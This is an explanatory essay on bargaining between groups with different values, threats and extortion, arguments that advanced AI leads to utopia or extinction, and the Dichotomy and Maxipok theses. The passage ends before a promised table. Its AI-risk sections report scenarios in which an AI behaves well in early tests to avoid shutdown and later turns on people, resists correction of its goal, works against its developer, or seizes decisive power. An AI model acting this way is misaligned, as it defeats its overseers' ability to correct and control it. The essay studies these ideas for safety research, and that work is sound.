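Shared power can work even between groups that continue to condemn each other's beliefs. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, changed how the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire handled religion. Catholics and Protestants now met separately on religious questions and had to negotiate an agreement, so neither side could outvote the other.

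The philosopher John Rawls used "modus vivendi" for an agreement that people accept only because it serves their ends. He contrasted it with an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different outlooks support the same arrangement for moral reasons of their own. A modus vivendi is fragile because it depends on a balance of power. If one side becomes far stronger by building an AI, that side no longer has a practical reason to keep the agreement. An overlapping consensus might survive such a change, but it requires some moral convergence, which is hard to secure.

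Majority rule alone protects minorities poorly. Forethought's researchers warn that a majority could ban activities that matter little to it but a lot to a minority. For example, 60 voters might each lose one unit of value if others created a new kind of digital mind, while 40 voters would each gain ten. The 60 could pass a ban that spares them a total loss of 60 but denies the other 40 a total gain of 400. If the minority could pay for permission, both groups could benefit. People may also vote to show loyalty to their side, without thinking much about the result.

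A veto gives minorities better protection, but it also lets them block things that most people want. In Northern Ireland, 30 members of the Assembly could demand that a measure win support from both unionists and nationalists. When a narrow majority of members voted for same-sex marriage in 2015, the Democratic Unionist Party used this procedure to block it. Same-sex marriage became legal there only after the British Parliament acted in 2019. In the old Polish parliament, a single deputy could end a session and cancel its decisions. Foreign powers paid deputies to do so, which helped keep Poland weak, and by 1795 its neighbours had taken all its territory.

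Vetoes make whatever happens without an agreement more likely, so they are a moderating force when that outcome is a tolerable peace. When the outcome is an epidemic or a race to seize star systems, a veto may only protect the people who benefit from delay.

The timing of a settlement also matters. Forethought's researchers point out that satisfying people through Nash bargaining can take fewer resources before they become very rich. The woman who wanted both a comfortable house and more followers for her faith might settle early for a guarantee of comfort, but with a fortune she would insist on more followers. But an early settlement would have to bind people who hadn't yet thought much about what they wanted.

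### When one side can win outright

Some readers of drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would probably create an excellent future. They expected the dictator, given time and good advice, to work out what was valuable and pursue it. This depends entirely on the dictator's reflection, since there would be no trading partners or rivals to correct a mistake. The advice may also be poor, because dictators can choose their advisers and may prefer those who say that everything is going well.

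Forethought's researchers add that a small ruling group is less likely than a large one to include anyone with the correct moral view. Suppose one person in a thousand holds that view. Ten people picked at random have about a 1% chance of including someone who does, while 10,000 almost certainly include several. Rulers aren't picked at random, though, and people who fight their way to power may be less likely than average to hold the correct view.

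In the example of near and far units, both sides can gain from a bargain even when one is much stronger. Suppose A and B could fight for all 100 units, with an even chance of winning and no damage from the fighting. On average, A would get 50 and B would get 54.5, the same as from an equal split. Both would do better with the deal that gives A 90 and B 100. If A had a 95% chance of winning, it would expect 95 from a fight and would reject that deal. But A could still offer B four near units and keep the other 96. Those four units would be worth 40 to B, compared with the 5.45 it could expect from fighting.

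In principle, even a very weak group can get something it values from a very strong one. But when A is certain to win, B has nothing to bargain with. B also needs to know that A will keep its promise after growing stronger. If A can take back the four near units next year, B may decide to fight now, while it still has a small chance of winning.

Forethought's researchers reject the view that people who doubt others will ever share their ideals should mainly seek as much power as possible. They imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power who spends a lifetime increasing it a hundredfold. This raises the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if that person ruled alone. If people do tend to converge, the same person could probably achieve more by slightly improving humanity's chances of survival or the quality of its future. The argument works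 for someone with so little power, but it is much less likely to persuade the head of a leading AI company or a superpower, who might realistically hope for far more.

### Objecting to what others do with their share

Dividing resources works best when each side is indifferent to what the other does with its share, but some views make that difficult. A post in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures are those with recognisably human values, and a future run by AI successors might seem empty. On the opposing view, which the post links to Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", a great future has to be radically different from humanity today. People on both sides want to prevent an obvious AI catastrophe, but they might disagree profoundly about what should come next.

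Whether these two groups can compromise depends on whether humanity-forever supporters see a galaxy of AI successors as worthless or as a moral disaster. If they see it as worthless, they lose only that galaxy when others settle it, but if they see it as a disaster, every such galaxy makes the universe worse in their view.

In the earlier example, suppose B thinks that each unit A uses does harm worth 0.5. With an equal split, A uses 50 units, so B's value falls from 54.5 to 29.5. With the trade, A uses 90 units, so B's value falls from 100 to 55. B still prefers the trade. But if the harm is 2 per unit, B gets −45.5 from the equal split and −80 from the trade, so B will refuse to trade and would rather A had no resources at all.

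The groups may still reach a deal if A has a less objectionable way to use its units. Suppose B doesn't mind this alternative and A considers it 80% as good as its preferred use. If A accepted that restriction in exchange for all 90 far units, it would get 72, which is better than the 50 it gets from an equal split. B would get 100. A gains from this deal as long as the restricted use is more than five-ninths as good to it as the unrestricted one. However, somebody would have to check that A kept its promise in distant star systems.

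Such a compromise isn't available to people who think any settlement of other stars is a catastrophe, though they could still prefer a deal that kept half the stars wild to one that kept none, if they valued each wild star separately. People who think a single star system full of suffering could spoil an otherwise wonderful future have less room to bargain, because they can't accept a small share of suffering in return for a large share of something good.

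### Threats

Strong moral objections also give other people a way to apply pressure. Suppose A and B have made their trade, so that A has 90 and B has 100. A could now threaten to use one far unit on something B considers dreadful, which B values at −60, unless B hands over five near units. If B agrees, A has 95 and B has 50. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A has 89 and B has 40. B does better by agreeing, but is far worse off than if A had never made the threat.

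A would lose a unit and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so it has to convince B that it would do so anyway. B could respond with a binding promise never to pay, which would remove A's reason to threaten. The worst outcome occurs if both sides bind themselves and neither learns of the other's commitment in time. Better technology for making unbreakable commitments could therefore help people make credible threats as well as honest contracts.

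Moral trade can encourage a milder kind of extortion. Ord notes that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He thinks this won't make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering to pay if their offers made things worse. That answer works for voluntary offers, but it doesn't help someone whose enemy already knows what they care about and can harm it.

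Forethought's researchers consider threats one of the main dangers to a future built on compromise, although they say they haven't studied the subject closely. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things. If resources used for something bad do 100 times as much harm as the same resources could do good, then using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would cancel the value of the other 99%. Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples.

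Researchers have published little about how to prevent this, partly because spreading knowledge of threats may make them more common. In 2018, Tobias Baumann of the Center on Long-Term Risk described a proposal to give an AI system a harmless extra goal, such as preventing the creation of a certain kind of metal sphere. If the AI cared about the spheres as much as about what really mattered, an extortionist could threaten to make spheres, and nobody would suffer if the AI refused the demand. For this to work, the extortionist would have to believe that the AI cared about the spheres, and the AI could still lose resources by giving in.

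Laws against extortion are a more familiar remedy, but Forethought's researchers doubt that groups with very different values would all agree to such a system and keep it stable. The groups would first have to settle what counts as a threat. If group A announces that it will use its own land in a way that group B hates, then offers to drop the plan for a price, the two may disagree about whether the offer is a trade or extortion.

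## The argument that advanced AI leads to utopia or extinction

A weak group can bargain with a strong one only while the strong one has some reason to listen. The utopia-or-extinction argument concerns an AI so powerful that it would have no such reason. In full, the argument has six premises:

1. AI becomes vastly more capable than people.
2. One AI system, or a group that wants the same things, gains decisive power, meaning enough to overcome everyone else.
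3. The goals behind that power either match human interests or miss them.
4. Goals that miss leave no room for people.
5. Goals that match bring abundance.
6. The result is permanent.

Premise 3 sounds like a truism, because any goal either matches what people care about or doesn't. The controversial part is that a goal reflecting 90% of what people care about still counts as a miss, so by premise 4 it must also end with everyone dead.

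### Where the premises came from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He was more hopeful than many later writers, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine soon.

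How fast such an explosion would go depends on how hard each improvement is. Suppose each redesign doubles the speed of research, and the first takes a year. If later redesigns are equally hard, the next takes six months and the one after that three, so any number of them would fit into two years. If each is twice as hard as the last, every redesign takes a year. More generally, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts observes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that technology already helps to improve technology, so a feedback loop alone doesn't imply an explosion.

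Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) supplied much of the case for premise 4. His examples are worthless futures that result from a goal lacking one component of human values, such as a future whose inhabitants cannot feel boredom. Some of these futures still contain people, so the argument for extinction also depends on the AI having the power to rebuild the world and a use for the resources that keep people alive.

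Bostrom combined these parts in *Superintelligence*. He argued that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so a more intelligent AI is not necessarily kinder. He called the power in premise 2 a "decisive strategic advantage" and explained how a project with a modest lead might gain it during a fast intelligence explosion. He also warned that a weak AI with bad goals might behave well to avoid being switched off, then act against people once it was strong. If so, an AI's good behaviour in early tests is poor evidence that its goals are good.

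Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more certain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training rather than programming their goals directly. Training that rewards good behaviour may produce a desire for something else that accompanied it. Evolution, for example, favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but people developed a taste for sweetness and invented sweeteners without calories. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want governments to stop anyone from building one, and they are forecasting what happens if governments fail.

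In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. Late in 2027, a leading American company finds signs that its best AI is working against it. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 its AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can understand, and people become enormously rich while a small committee controls the AI. The scenario makes both extremes easy to imagine, but the number of endings was a writing choice and doesn't show that only two outcomes are possible.

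The heads of AI companies have also described both extremes. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s. He wanted companies to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country held too much of it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had earlier written that AI might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five or ten years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warned of AI systems that turn against people, weapons that kill millions and AI-backed tyranny, though he rejected the view that disaster is inevitable.

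Many company leaders accept more of the argument than their optimism suggests. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts by what they expect from AI and finds that many leaders and researchers at the main companies agree that nobody could control a misaligned superintelligence. These leaders differ from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly in expecting someone to solve alignment in time. They therefore disagree about which outcome in premise 3 will occur, and much less about what would happen if alignment failed.

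### When a goal leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides the best-known formal support for premise 4. In its model, people care about L goods, but the goal they give an AI covers only J of them, where J is smaller than L. U(s) measures how good a state of the world s is for people, and it rises with every good. C(s) measures the resources that s requires, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. The AI keeps raising its score on the goal it was given for as long as it can.

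One of their examples is a website that uses AI to rank posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the wellbeing of the community. The last two are harder to measure, so the AI's goal includes only the first two. True value is the sum of the four goods, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and wellbeing but little revenue or engagement.

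| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | AI's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The AI's score keeps rising, but true value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. Someone who watched only the first half would think the AI was working well.

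Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every good left out of its goal ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the AI could reduce that good a little further and spend the freed resources on something in its goal. This needn't be a disaster, since the website still ends with 71% of the best possible value because diversity and wellbeing can't fall below zero.

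Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if the benefit from each extra unit of a good, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the good increases. The second is that at least one omitted good can fall far enough. For example, let true value be 5 ln(1 + p) + q, where the AI pursues only p, and p + q can't exceed 10. The best possible value is about 14. If q can't fall below 0, the AI ends at a value of 12. If q can fall to −10, the value is 5.2, and if q can fall to −90, it is about −67.

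The second condition seems plausible for human survival. People need farmland, clean air and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI that could rebuild the Earth's surface could destroy all of these. The first condition depends more on what people value. If they were willing to trade one good for another at a fixed rate, without limit, and the AI could trade them at the same rate, leaving one good out would do no harm.

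The theorem also assumes that nobody can correct the AI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an AI does no such damage if it leaves every good omitted from its goal as it was, though they admit this is hard when nobody has a full list of those goods. People can also update the goal at regular intervals to cover whatever they currently care about most. This works if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing its goal. With both safeguards, the model reaches the best possible state. So the theorem supports premise 4 only if people can't correct the AI, which premises 2 and 6 assume.

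### When a goal leaves nothing out

An AI whose goals include everything people care about may still not produce a good outcome, because it may weigh those things differently than people do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such goals in response to Neth's objection that the original model considers only goals that leave something out.

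Suppose an AI runs a restaurant. People value the results at 2m + c, where m is meals served and c is customer satisfaction, but the AI values them at m + 2c. If the restaurant can produce any mixture with m + c up to 10, the best result for people is all meals, which they value at 20. The AI produces only satisfaction, which people value at 10, half the best result. If the limit is instead m² + c² ≤ 100, the AI chooses a mixture that people value at 80% of their best result. The same mistake in the goal can therefore be serious or mild, depending on which combinations are possible.

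Cross and colleagues also ask whether testing could catch a dangerous goal. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People score the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The AI agrees on the first three but scores the crash at 1, so it causes it. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and one wrong score could cause a crash.

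For worlds that vary smoothly, they prove that dangerous goals can pass any test that tolerates even a tiny amount of disagreement. They construct such a goal by adding a narrow spike to human values at the worst possible state, which a sufficiently powerful AI would then seek. They admit that this goal isn't natural, and expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to suit people well. The proof shows that some goals that pass are dangerous, but not how often training would produce one.

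One safeguard is a "quantilizer", an AI that chooses at random from, say, the highest-scoring 1% of options instead of always choosing the top one. Suppose a railway has 20 switches, and one setting that causes a crash is wrongly scored as the best. A quantilizer would cause the crash about once in 10,000 choices, while an ordinary maximiser would cause it every time. However, a quantilizer would also rarely pick the setting that is actually best.

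### How close is close enough

Grace doubts that a near miss would be so bad. People's values differ even after long reflection, so "human values" cover a range. If an AI's values fell within that range, a future under the AI would be no worse for most people than a future under some other human. How reassuring this is depends on how highly people rate one another's ideals. Someone who rates every other person's ideal 1 out of 100 will find little comfort in an AI that resembles another person.

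She also thinks that machine learning makes the kind of mistake Yudkowsky describes unlikely. A face without a nose no longer looks like a face, but image generators hardly ever leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. In her view, someone writing down human values by hand, which was closer to the plan in 2009, might similarly forget boredom, but an AI that learned from many examples would probably make smaller errors. One of her readers replied that values, unlike faces, can't be observed directly, so an AI would have to infer them from behaviour, which may reflect errors, accidents or the wrong values.

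Image generators also have an easier task than powerful planners. They need to produce typical faces, and a rare odd one does little harm. An AI that searches every possible state for the one with the highest score is much more likely to find a state that scores highly only because its goal is wrong, as in the railway example. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about systems that imitate ordinary good behaviour than about those that search hard for something better.

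Grace questions whether AI systems would search that hard. A thermostat pushes a room towards a temperature, but it doesn't try to acquire more resources to heat the room better. Many useful AI systems could be more like the thermostat, and customers who found relentless maximisers dangerous would have a reason to buy these instead. Part of this reply is now out of date. In 2022 Grace could describe a market that mostly wanted systems like DALL-E, which turns a request into a picture. By May 2026 METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. But a system can work on one task for a long time without trying to control everything that might affect it.

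Goals can also be too short-term to justify a takeover. A player who wants to win a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time gathering resources for later games. Even a long-term goal may not justify a takeover. Grace says that ruling the universe would help her love life if it took no effort, but it would take so much that the idea is laughable. A takeover would be easier for a superintelligence, but the argument works only if it would be easy enough to be a better option than every peaceful plan.

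The same reasoning seems to imply that corporations will wipe out humanity, which few people expect. Corporations also pursue goals that don't match human interests, gather power and achieve things no individual could. A defender of the argument can reply that corporations depend on human staff and customers. Grace accepts that this may be a real difference, but defenders then have to explain why AI systems won't depend on people in the same way. The obvious explanation is that AI will automate human labour, so the defender's reply is weaker the more work still needs humans.

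### Whether anyone gains decisive power

The usual argument for premise 2 starts with automated AI research. Amadori and colleagues describe a country or company whose lead in AI keeps growing because its AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The leader then uses its AI to invent weapons that rivals can't match, perhaps including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's nuclear forces. It could gain decisive power this way and keep control of its AI, or it could lose that power to the AI.

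Grace replies that individual intelligence has never brought much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because of what millions of other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed about 100,000 people for several years. The brilliant mathematician John von Neumann could not reduce it to an afternoon's work, and neither could a machine somewhat cleverer than him.

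This is a good reply to stories about one slightly superhuman machine, but a weaker one to stories about millions of copies that work quickly and share what they learn. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total, how much of it serves their own goals, and how much serves a takeover. People also use AI tools, which narrows the gap between them and AI systems. An AI without property, votes or trust may struggle to turn intelligence into power unless people give it those things.

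Extinction could also happen without a single winner. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Critch and Tsimerman describe five ways nearly everyone might die, sorted by who, if anyone, intends to kill. In the case that neither people nor robots intend, no single AI rules the world. Robots gradually take over most jobs and become the main customers for what other robots make. Solar panels become more profitable than farms, and most of the remaining people starve.

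In another of their scenarios, rival states give millions of drones automatic rules for when to strike back. One border violation triggers a response that causes a larger violation, and the war escalates until it kills almost everyone. Critch and Tsimerman present these scenarios as possibilities to prevent and attach no probabilities to them. If any of them is realistic, denying premise 2 doesn't remove the risk of extinction. But a world with many competing powers also has many ways to end up between the extremes, so the claim that only two outcomes are likely still depends on premise 2.

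### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the argument from the opposite direction. They reduce it to two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. They then ask how people could survive, and find four main stories:

- Technical plateau: the science turns out to be too hard, so nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
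- Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but destroying humanity would not serve its goals.
- Oversight: some powerful systems would destroy humanity if they could, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each story has its own difficulties. Rapid progress and heavy investment are evidence against a technical plateau. A ban would have to hold worldwide even though each country and company could gain by breaking it. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident might persuade governments to act. If so, preventing small accidents could make a ban less likely.

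People could survive through alignment even if the AI didn't love them. An AI that cared only about abstract mathematics might ignore them, and one that wanted to explore space might leave. But both would need energy and computers, and people might try to regain control of them. If an AI left without doing anything useful, companies would have a reason to build another that stayed and worked.

Even with oversight, small risks add up. A 0.1% chance of destruction each year gives a 63% chance over a thousand years. But AI could also improve the safeguards. If that yearly risk halved every century, the total would never exceed about 18%. Cappelen and colleagues expect that new abilities will sometimes be too much for old safeguards, so the total depends on how dangerous those periods are and whether they become rarer.

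To combine the stories, they treat them as four layers of protection. Let t, c, a and o be the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

P(destruction) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o)

| Outlook | t | c | a | o | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
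| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the strong optimist is too confident and that the risk is probably at least 5%. For example, someone who gives a plateau at most an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of success to keep their estimate of the risk below 5%.

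The inputs to this calculation are easy to get wrong. People should estimate each layer's chance of failure on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed, but they may instead judge each layer separately. Suppose AI safety is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of four layers has a 90% chance of working in the easy case and a 10% chance in the hard case. Judged alone, each layer has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the four chances gives a 6.25% chance of destruction. The real chance is about 33%, the average of 0.01% in the easy case and 65.6% in the hard case. It is higher because one layer's failure makes the hard case more likely, and the other layers are then more likely to fail too.

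Adding more stories can push the answer the other way. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success lowers the moderate optimist's risk to about 3%. Splitting one story into two can also lower the risk if people give each half a generous chance of its own. A long list of ways to survive may therefore make survival seem likelier than it is, just as a long list of conditions for disaster can make disaster seem unlikely.

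The result also depends on the time period and the definition of "destruction". Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, so a technical plateau that lasts a century doesn't count as success. By "destruction" they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for millennia, or AI so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. A world in which AI governs but people otherwise run their own lives counts as survival. Their figures are therefore not forecasts of extinction or utopia, and several of their survival stories lead to neither. A successful ban, for instance, would leave people with roughly the technology they already have.

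### What an obedient AI would deliver

Premise 5 gets much less attention than the extinction half and needs separate support. Even a perfectly obedient AI does only what its owner wants. The website's owner might learn exactly how the ranking affects the community and still choose advertising revenue. A fanatic could want something far worse.

Owners can also use obedient AI to fight one another. Cappelen and colleagues point out that companies want AI workers that will help them beat their competitors. In the drone war, the machines follow their governments' rules and almost everyone dies, even though every system could be aligned with its owner. Premise 3 is about goals that match human interests, and the argument goes wrong if it equates human interests with the owner's wishes.

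Abundance makes it easier to be generous. If AI multiplied a country's output by a thousand and the AI's owners kept 99% of it, the remaining 1% would still be ten times the country's previous output. Even fairly selfish owners might share that much, from kindness or to avoid trouble, but they wouldn't have to, because they would no longer depend on workers or soldiers. Altman's second step, spreading superintelligence widely, addresses this problem directly, but it also gives more people the means to do harm.

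AI might also bring less abundance than its owners promise. Grace notes that some things leave little room for improvement, such as forks, which are already about 95% as good as they can be. Progress could be extremely fast where thinking is the main obstacle, but medicine also has to wait for trials and for patients' bodies to respond. If lawyers on both sides have brilliant AI, their clients might win no more often than before. The world could still become much richer despite these limits, but they make it less certain that an aligned superintelligence would make it superb soon.

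Premise 6 is also harder to satisfy for utopia than for extinction, because extinction is permanent but a good future can later end. A generous owner may die or change their mind, or a rival may steal the system. The owner could try to prevent this by making the arrangement permanent, but that would also make any mistakes in it permanent.

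## Whether the value of the future falls into two clusters

A permanent mistake could destroy a little of the future's value or nearly all of it. If nearly every permanent mistake destroyed nearly all of it, possible futures would be either close to the best or close to worthless. This claim about two clusters concerns how much futures are worth by some standard, and it could be true even if AI never killed anybody.

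### Bostrom's rule

In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that anyone who wants the greatest total welfare should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he recommended a similar rule to everyone trying to do good impartially. He called it Maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who follows the rule will make a catastrophe less likely rather than make a surviving civilisation better, if they can't do both.

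Bostrom thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if their value varies continuously. Similarly, a surgeon can compare operations by survival rate alone if patients either recover fully or die, but not if many survivors never walk again.

MacAskill and Assadi turned Bostrom's condition into a thesis they call Dichotomy. For every possible future, they ask how much difference intelligent life descended from humanity makes to the value of the universe. Dichotomy is true if, whatever we do, these differences form two clusters, one near zero and one at some high value, with very little probability between them. If a treaty could reliably produce a future worth half as much as the best, Dichotomy would be false.

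Dichotomy doesn't specify how likely each cluster is, so people who give catastrophe a 10% chance and people who give it a 90% chance can both accept it. The low cluster also contains worlds full of living people, such as permanent tyrannies.

MacAskill and Assadi derive Maxipok from Dichotomy by adding two assumptions that they consider fairly harmless. The first is that people can change the probability of ending up in the low cluster, and the second is that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters. If Dichotomy and both assumptions hold, an action that does nearly as much good as possible must do most of that good by preventing catastrophe.

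### Splitting an action's effect in two

A formula separates the effect of preventing catastrophe from the effect of improving the futures that avoid it:

ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

Here x is the action being considered, and b is a baseline in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on x. ΔEV_x is the gain in expected value from choosing x instead of b. P_x and P_b are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under x and b, and K_x and K_b are the average values of the future if no catastrophe happens. A catastrophe has zero value in the formula, so expected value is P_xK_x with the action and P_bK_b without it. Adding and subtracting P_xK_b splits the difference between these expected values into the two parts above. MacAskill and Assadi call the first part the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact.

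In one of their examples, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. Forming a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If K_b is 1, then P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95.

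| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | (1 − 0.99) × 1 | +0.01 |
| Trajectory impact | 1 × (0.95 − 1) | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.01 − 0.05 | −0.04 |

Under Maxipok, we should choose the world government even though it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. If the government instead removed a 10% risk of extinction, it would raise expected value by 0.05, and choosing it would be right.

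Maxipok's verdict also depends on the form the harm takes. Suppose the world government has a 5% chance of ruining the future completely and a 95% chance of doing no harm. Then P_x is 0.95, K_x is 1, and the total is (0.95 − 0.99) × 1, which is again −0.04. Maxipok now gives the right answer, which is to reject the government, because the harm comes as a new existential risk. It gave the wrong answer in the original example only because the government was certain to do moderate harm, and Dichotomy implies that lasting harm is hardly ever moderate.

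### Whether good societies drift towards the best one

One reason to expect two clusters, suggested by Bostrom, is that many civilisations that are good enough might get closer and closer to the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls objects that come close enough into orbit or into the planet, while objects further out escape. In the same way, any society that achieves 1% of possible value might go on to achieve 90%.

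*Beyond Maxipok*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a possible mechanism. Reaching a great future takes many correct decisions, and people are extremely unlikely to get them all right by luck, so it requires a process that reliably makes good decisions. Such a process would probably get nearly everything right and hand power only to successors that were at least as wise.

Suppose the future depends on ten decisions, and each wrong one destroys 90% of the remaining value. People who decide by tossing coins will get all ten right about once in a thousand tries. A process that is right 99.9% of the time will get all ten right in 99% of tries. Whoever decides, the future keeps either all of its value or at most a tenth. But if each mistake destroys only 10% of the remaining value, the coin-tossers will typically make five mistakes and the future will still keep 59% of its value. Whether there are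 two clusters depends on how much value each mistake destroys, and the essay gives no evidence of how much that is.

MacAskill and Assadi object that surviving societies needn't converge on anything good. An immortal dictator could build almost any kind of society, and decisions made before anyone understood their importance might bind later generations. People may also know what is right and not care, or spend a fortune on a mistaken ideal, as the temple builders might. The LessWrong essayist accepts that a thoughtful dictatorship could permanently miss what matters, but expects such a future to be worth little compared with a great one.

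Convergence on a poor society would also produce two clusters. If competition forced every surviving civilisation into the same drab form, the future would contain either that form or nothing, so Dichotomy could be true even if nobody reached utopia. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that competition could be that powerful because they expect future people to restrain it.

### If value has an upper limit

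Two clusters could also appear because a very good future is easy to reach. Some views add up everyone's wellbeing and then apply a function that flattens out:

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o))

In this formula, o is a possible outcome and vᵢ(o) is the wellbeing of person i in that outcome, or zero if that person never exists. The function f always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a fixed limit. For example, the hyperbolic tangent stays below 1 and turns totals of 1, 2 and 3 into values of 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995. A future with a total of a million is hardly better than one with a total of 3. If most surviving civilisations have totals above 3, most will be worth about 1, and extinction will be worth 0.

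Many people's intuitions suggest that value has a limit. Few would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A limit also solves the puzzle of the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every coin toss until the first head. The average prize is infinite, but hardly anybody would give up everything they own to play. If value has a limit, no prize is good enough to justify an enormous sacrifice for a tiny chance of winning it.

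MacAskill and Assadi point out that the limit must fall within a narrow range. It has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but high enough that we are not close to it already, since otherwise humanity would have little left to gain by surviving. A limit also makes today's best choice depend on distant facts, such as how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because past happiness counts towards the limit. As the example of distant aliens showed, people who accept a limit may behave much like people whose values have none.

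Bad futures cause a more serious problem. Imagine that all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Ten times as many such beings seems many times worse, even to people who think that ten times as many happy people is only slightly better. MacAskill and Assadi test this with a gamble between a ten times larger hell and a painless end to civilisation. They find it plausible that a person already facing the smaller hell should take the gamble only if the larger one is less than 10% likely. (Their paper attaches the 10% to the painless end, but their claim that the larger hell is ten times as bad requires it the other way round.)

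If badness has no limit, surviving futures can be anywhere from excellent to unimaginably bad, so they don't form a single high cluster. MacAskill and Assadi argue that if a utopia in one solar system is already close to the upper limit on goodness, filling the roughly 10²² reachable star systems with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gave this outcome a probability above one in 10²² would then have to consider humanity's survival bad on average, and therefore worse than extinction, which contradicts Maxipok.

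One forum reader replied that such hells are very unlikely because beings who prefer death to life could choose to die, although somebody might still create suffering as a threat. That holds only if whoever ran the hell let its inhabitants die. Even a billionfold reduction in the probability of such a future would leave it far above one in 10²². A defender of limited value would do better to claim that badness is limited too, and accept that beyond some size a larger hell is hardly worse.

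### If one use of resources is far better than the rest

The value of the future might also fall into two clusters if one way of using resources produces vastly more value than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call this Extremity of the Best, and they call what the best use produces "valorium". For a hedonist, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that mass-produced it would have an enormously good future, while most others would achieve almost no value by comparison.

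The precise version of Extremity of the Best covers only the uses of resources that future people are likely to choose, excluding harmful uses and those that come close to the best. The claim is true if the remaining uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as uses at least 90% as good as the best.

This would turn many ideological extremes into two clusters. The table shows how a hedonist might score, as a percentage of the hedonist's ideal, several futures that use the same resources.

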